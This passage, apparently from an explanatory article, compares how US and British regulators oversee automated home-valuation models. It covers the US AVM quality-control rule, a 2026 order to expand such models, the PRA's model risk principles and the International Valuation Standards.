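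The rule still stands, as far as the public record shows. The FHFA's website still listed it as final in July 2026, and the agencies can't simply abandon a rule that Congress ordered them to write. Political pressure favors wider use of AVMs. In March 2026 President Trump signed an order directing bank regulators to expand alternative valuation models and require fewer appraisals for low-risk loans, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). If they do, more loans would depend on the controls that lenders design under the rule.

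### How Britain differs

The consulting firm CRA (2026) says countries' approaches to model risk are increasingly divergent. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* in 2023. The principles took effect in May 2024 and are aimed at banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

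The British text sets out the supervisor's expectations, so it is not law either. But the regulator asked each bank to assess itself against the principles and plan how to fix any shortcomings, and a named senior manager is responsible for the result. The US agencies ask only for clear roles and accountability.

The two texts also treat simple rules differently. The US definition excludes fixed rules that have no statistical or economic theory behind them. The British regulator asks banks to consider applying their model controls to such rules when they are important and complex enough. Under one of its five principles, banks should also justify, document and review adjustments they make to a model's results. A British bank that added 7% to thousands of valuations would struggle to argue that its model controls did not cover the change.

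Valuers also have the International Valuation Standards, which members of the professional body RICS apply in more than 140 countries. The standards allow automated models as long as a professional remains accountable for the valuation. They bind valuers through their profession, so a company in Britain or the United States that buys homes based on its own model's estimates can ignore them.
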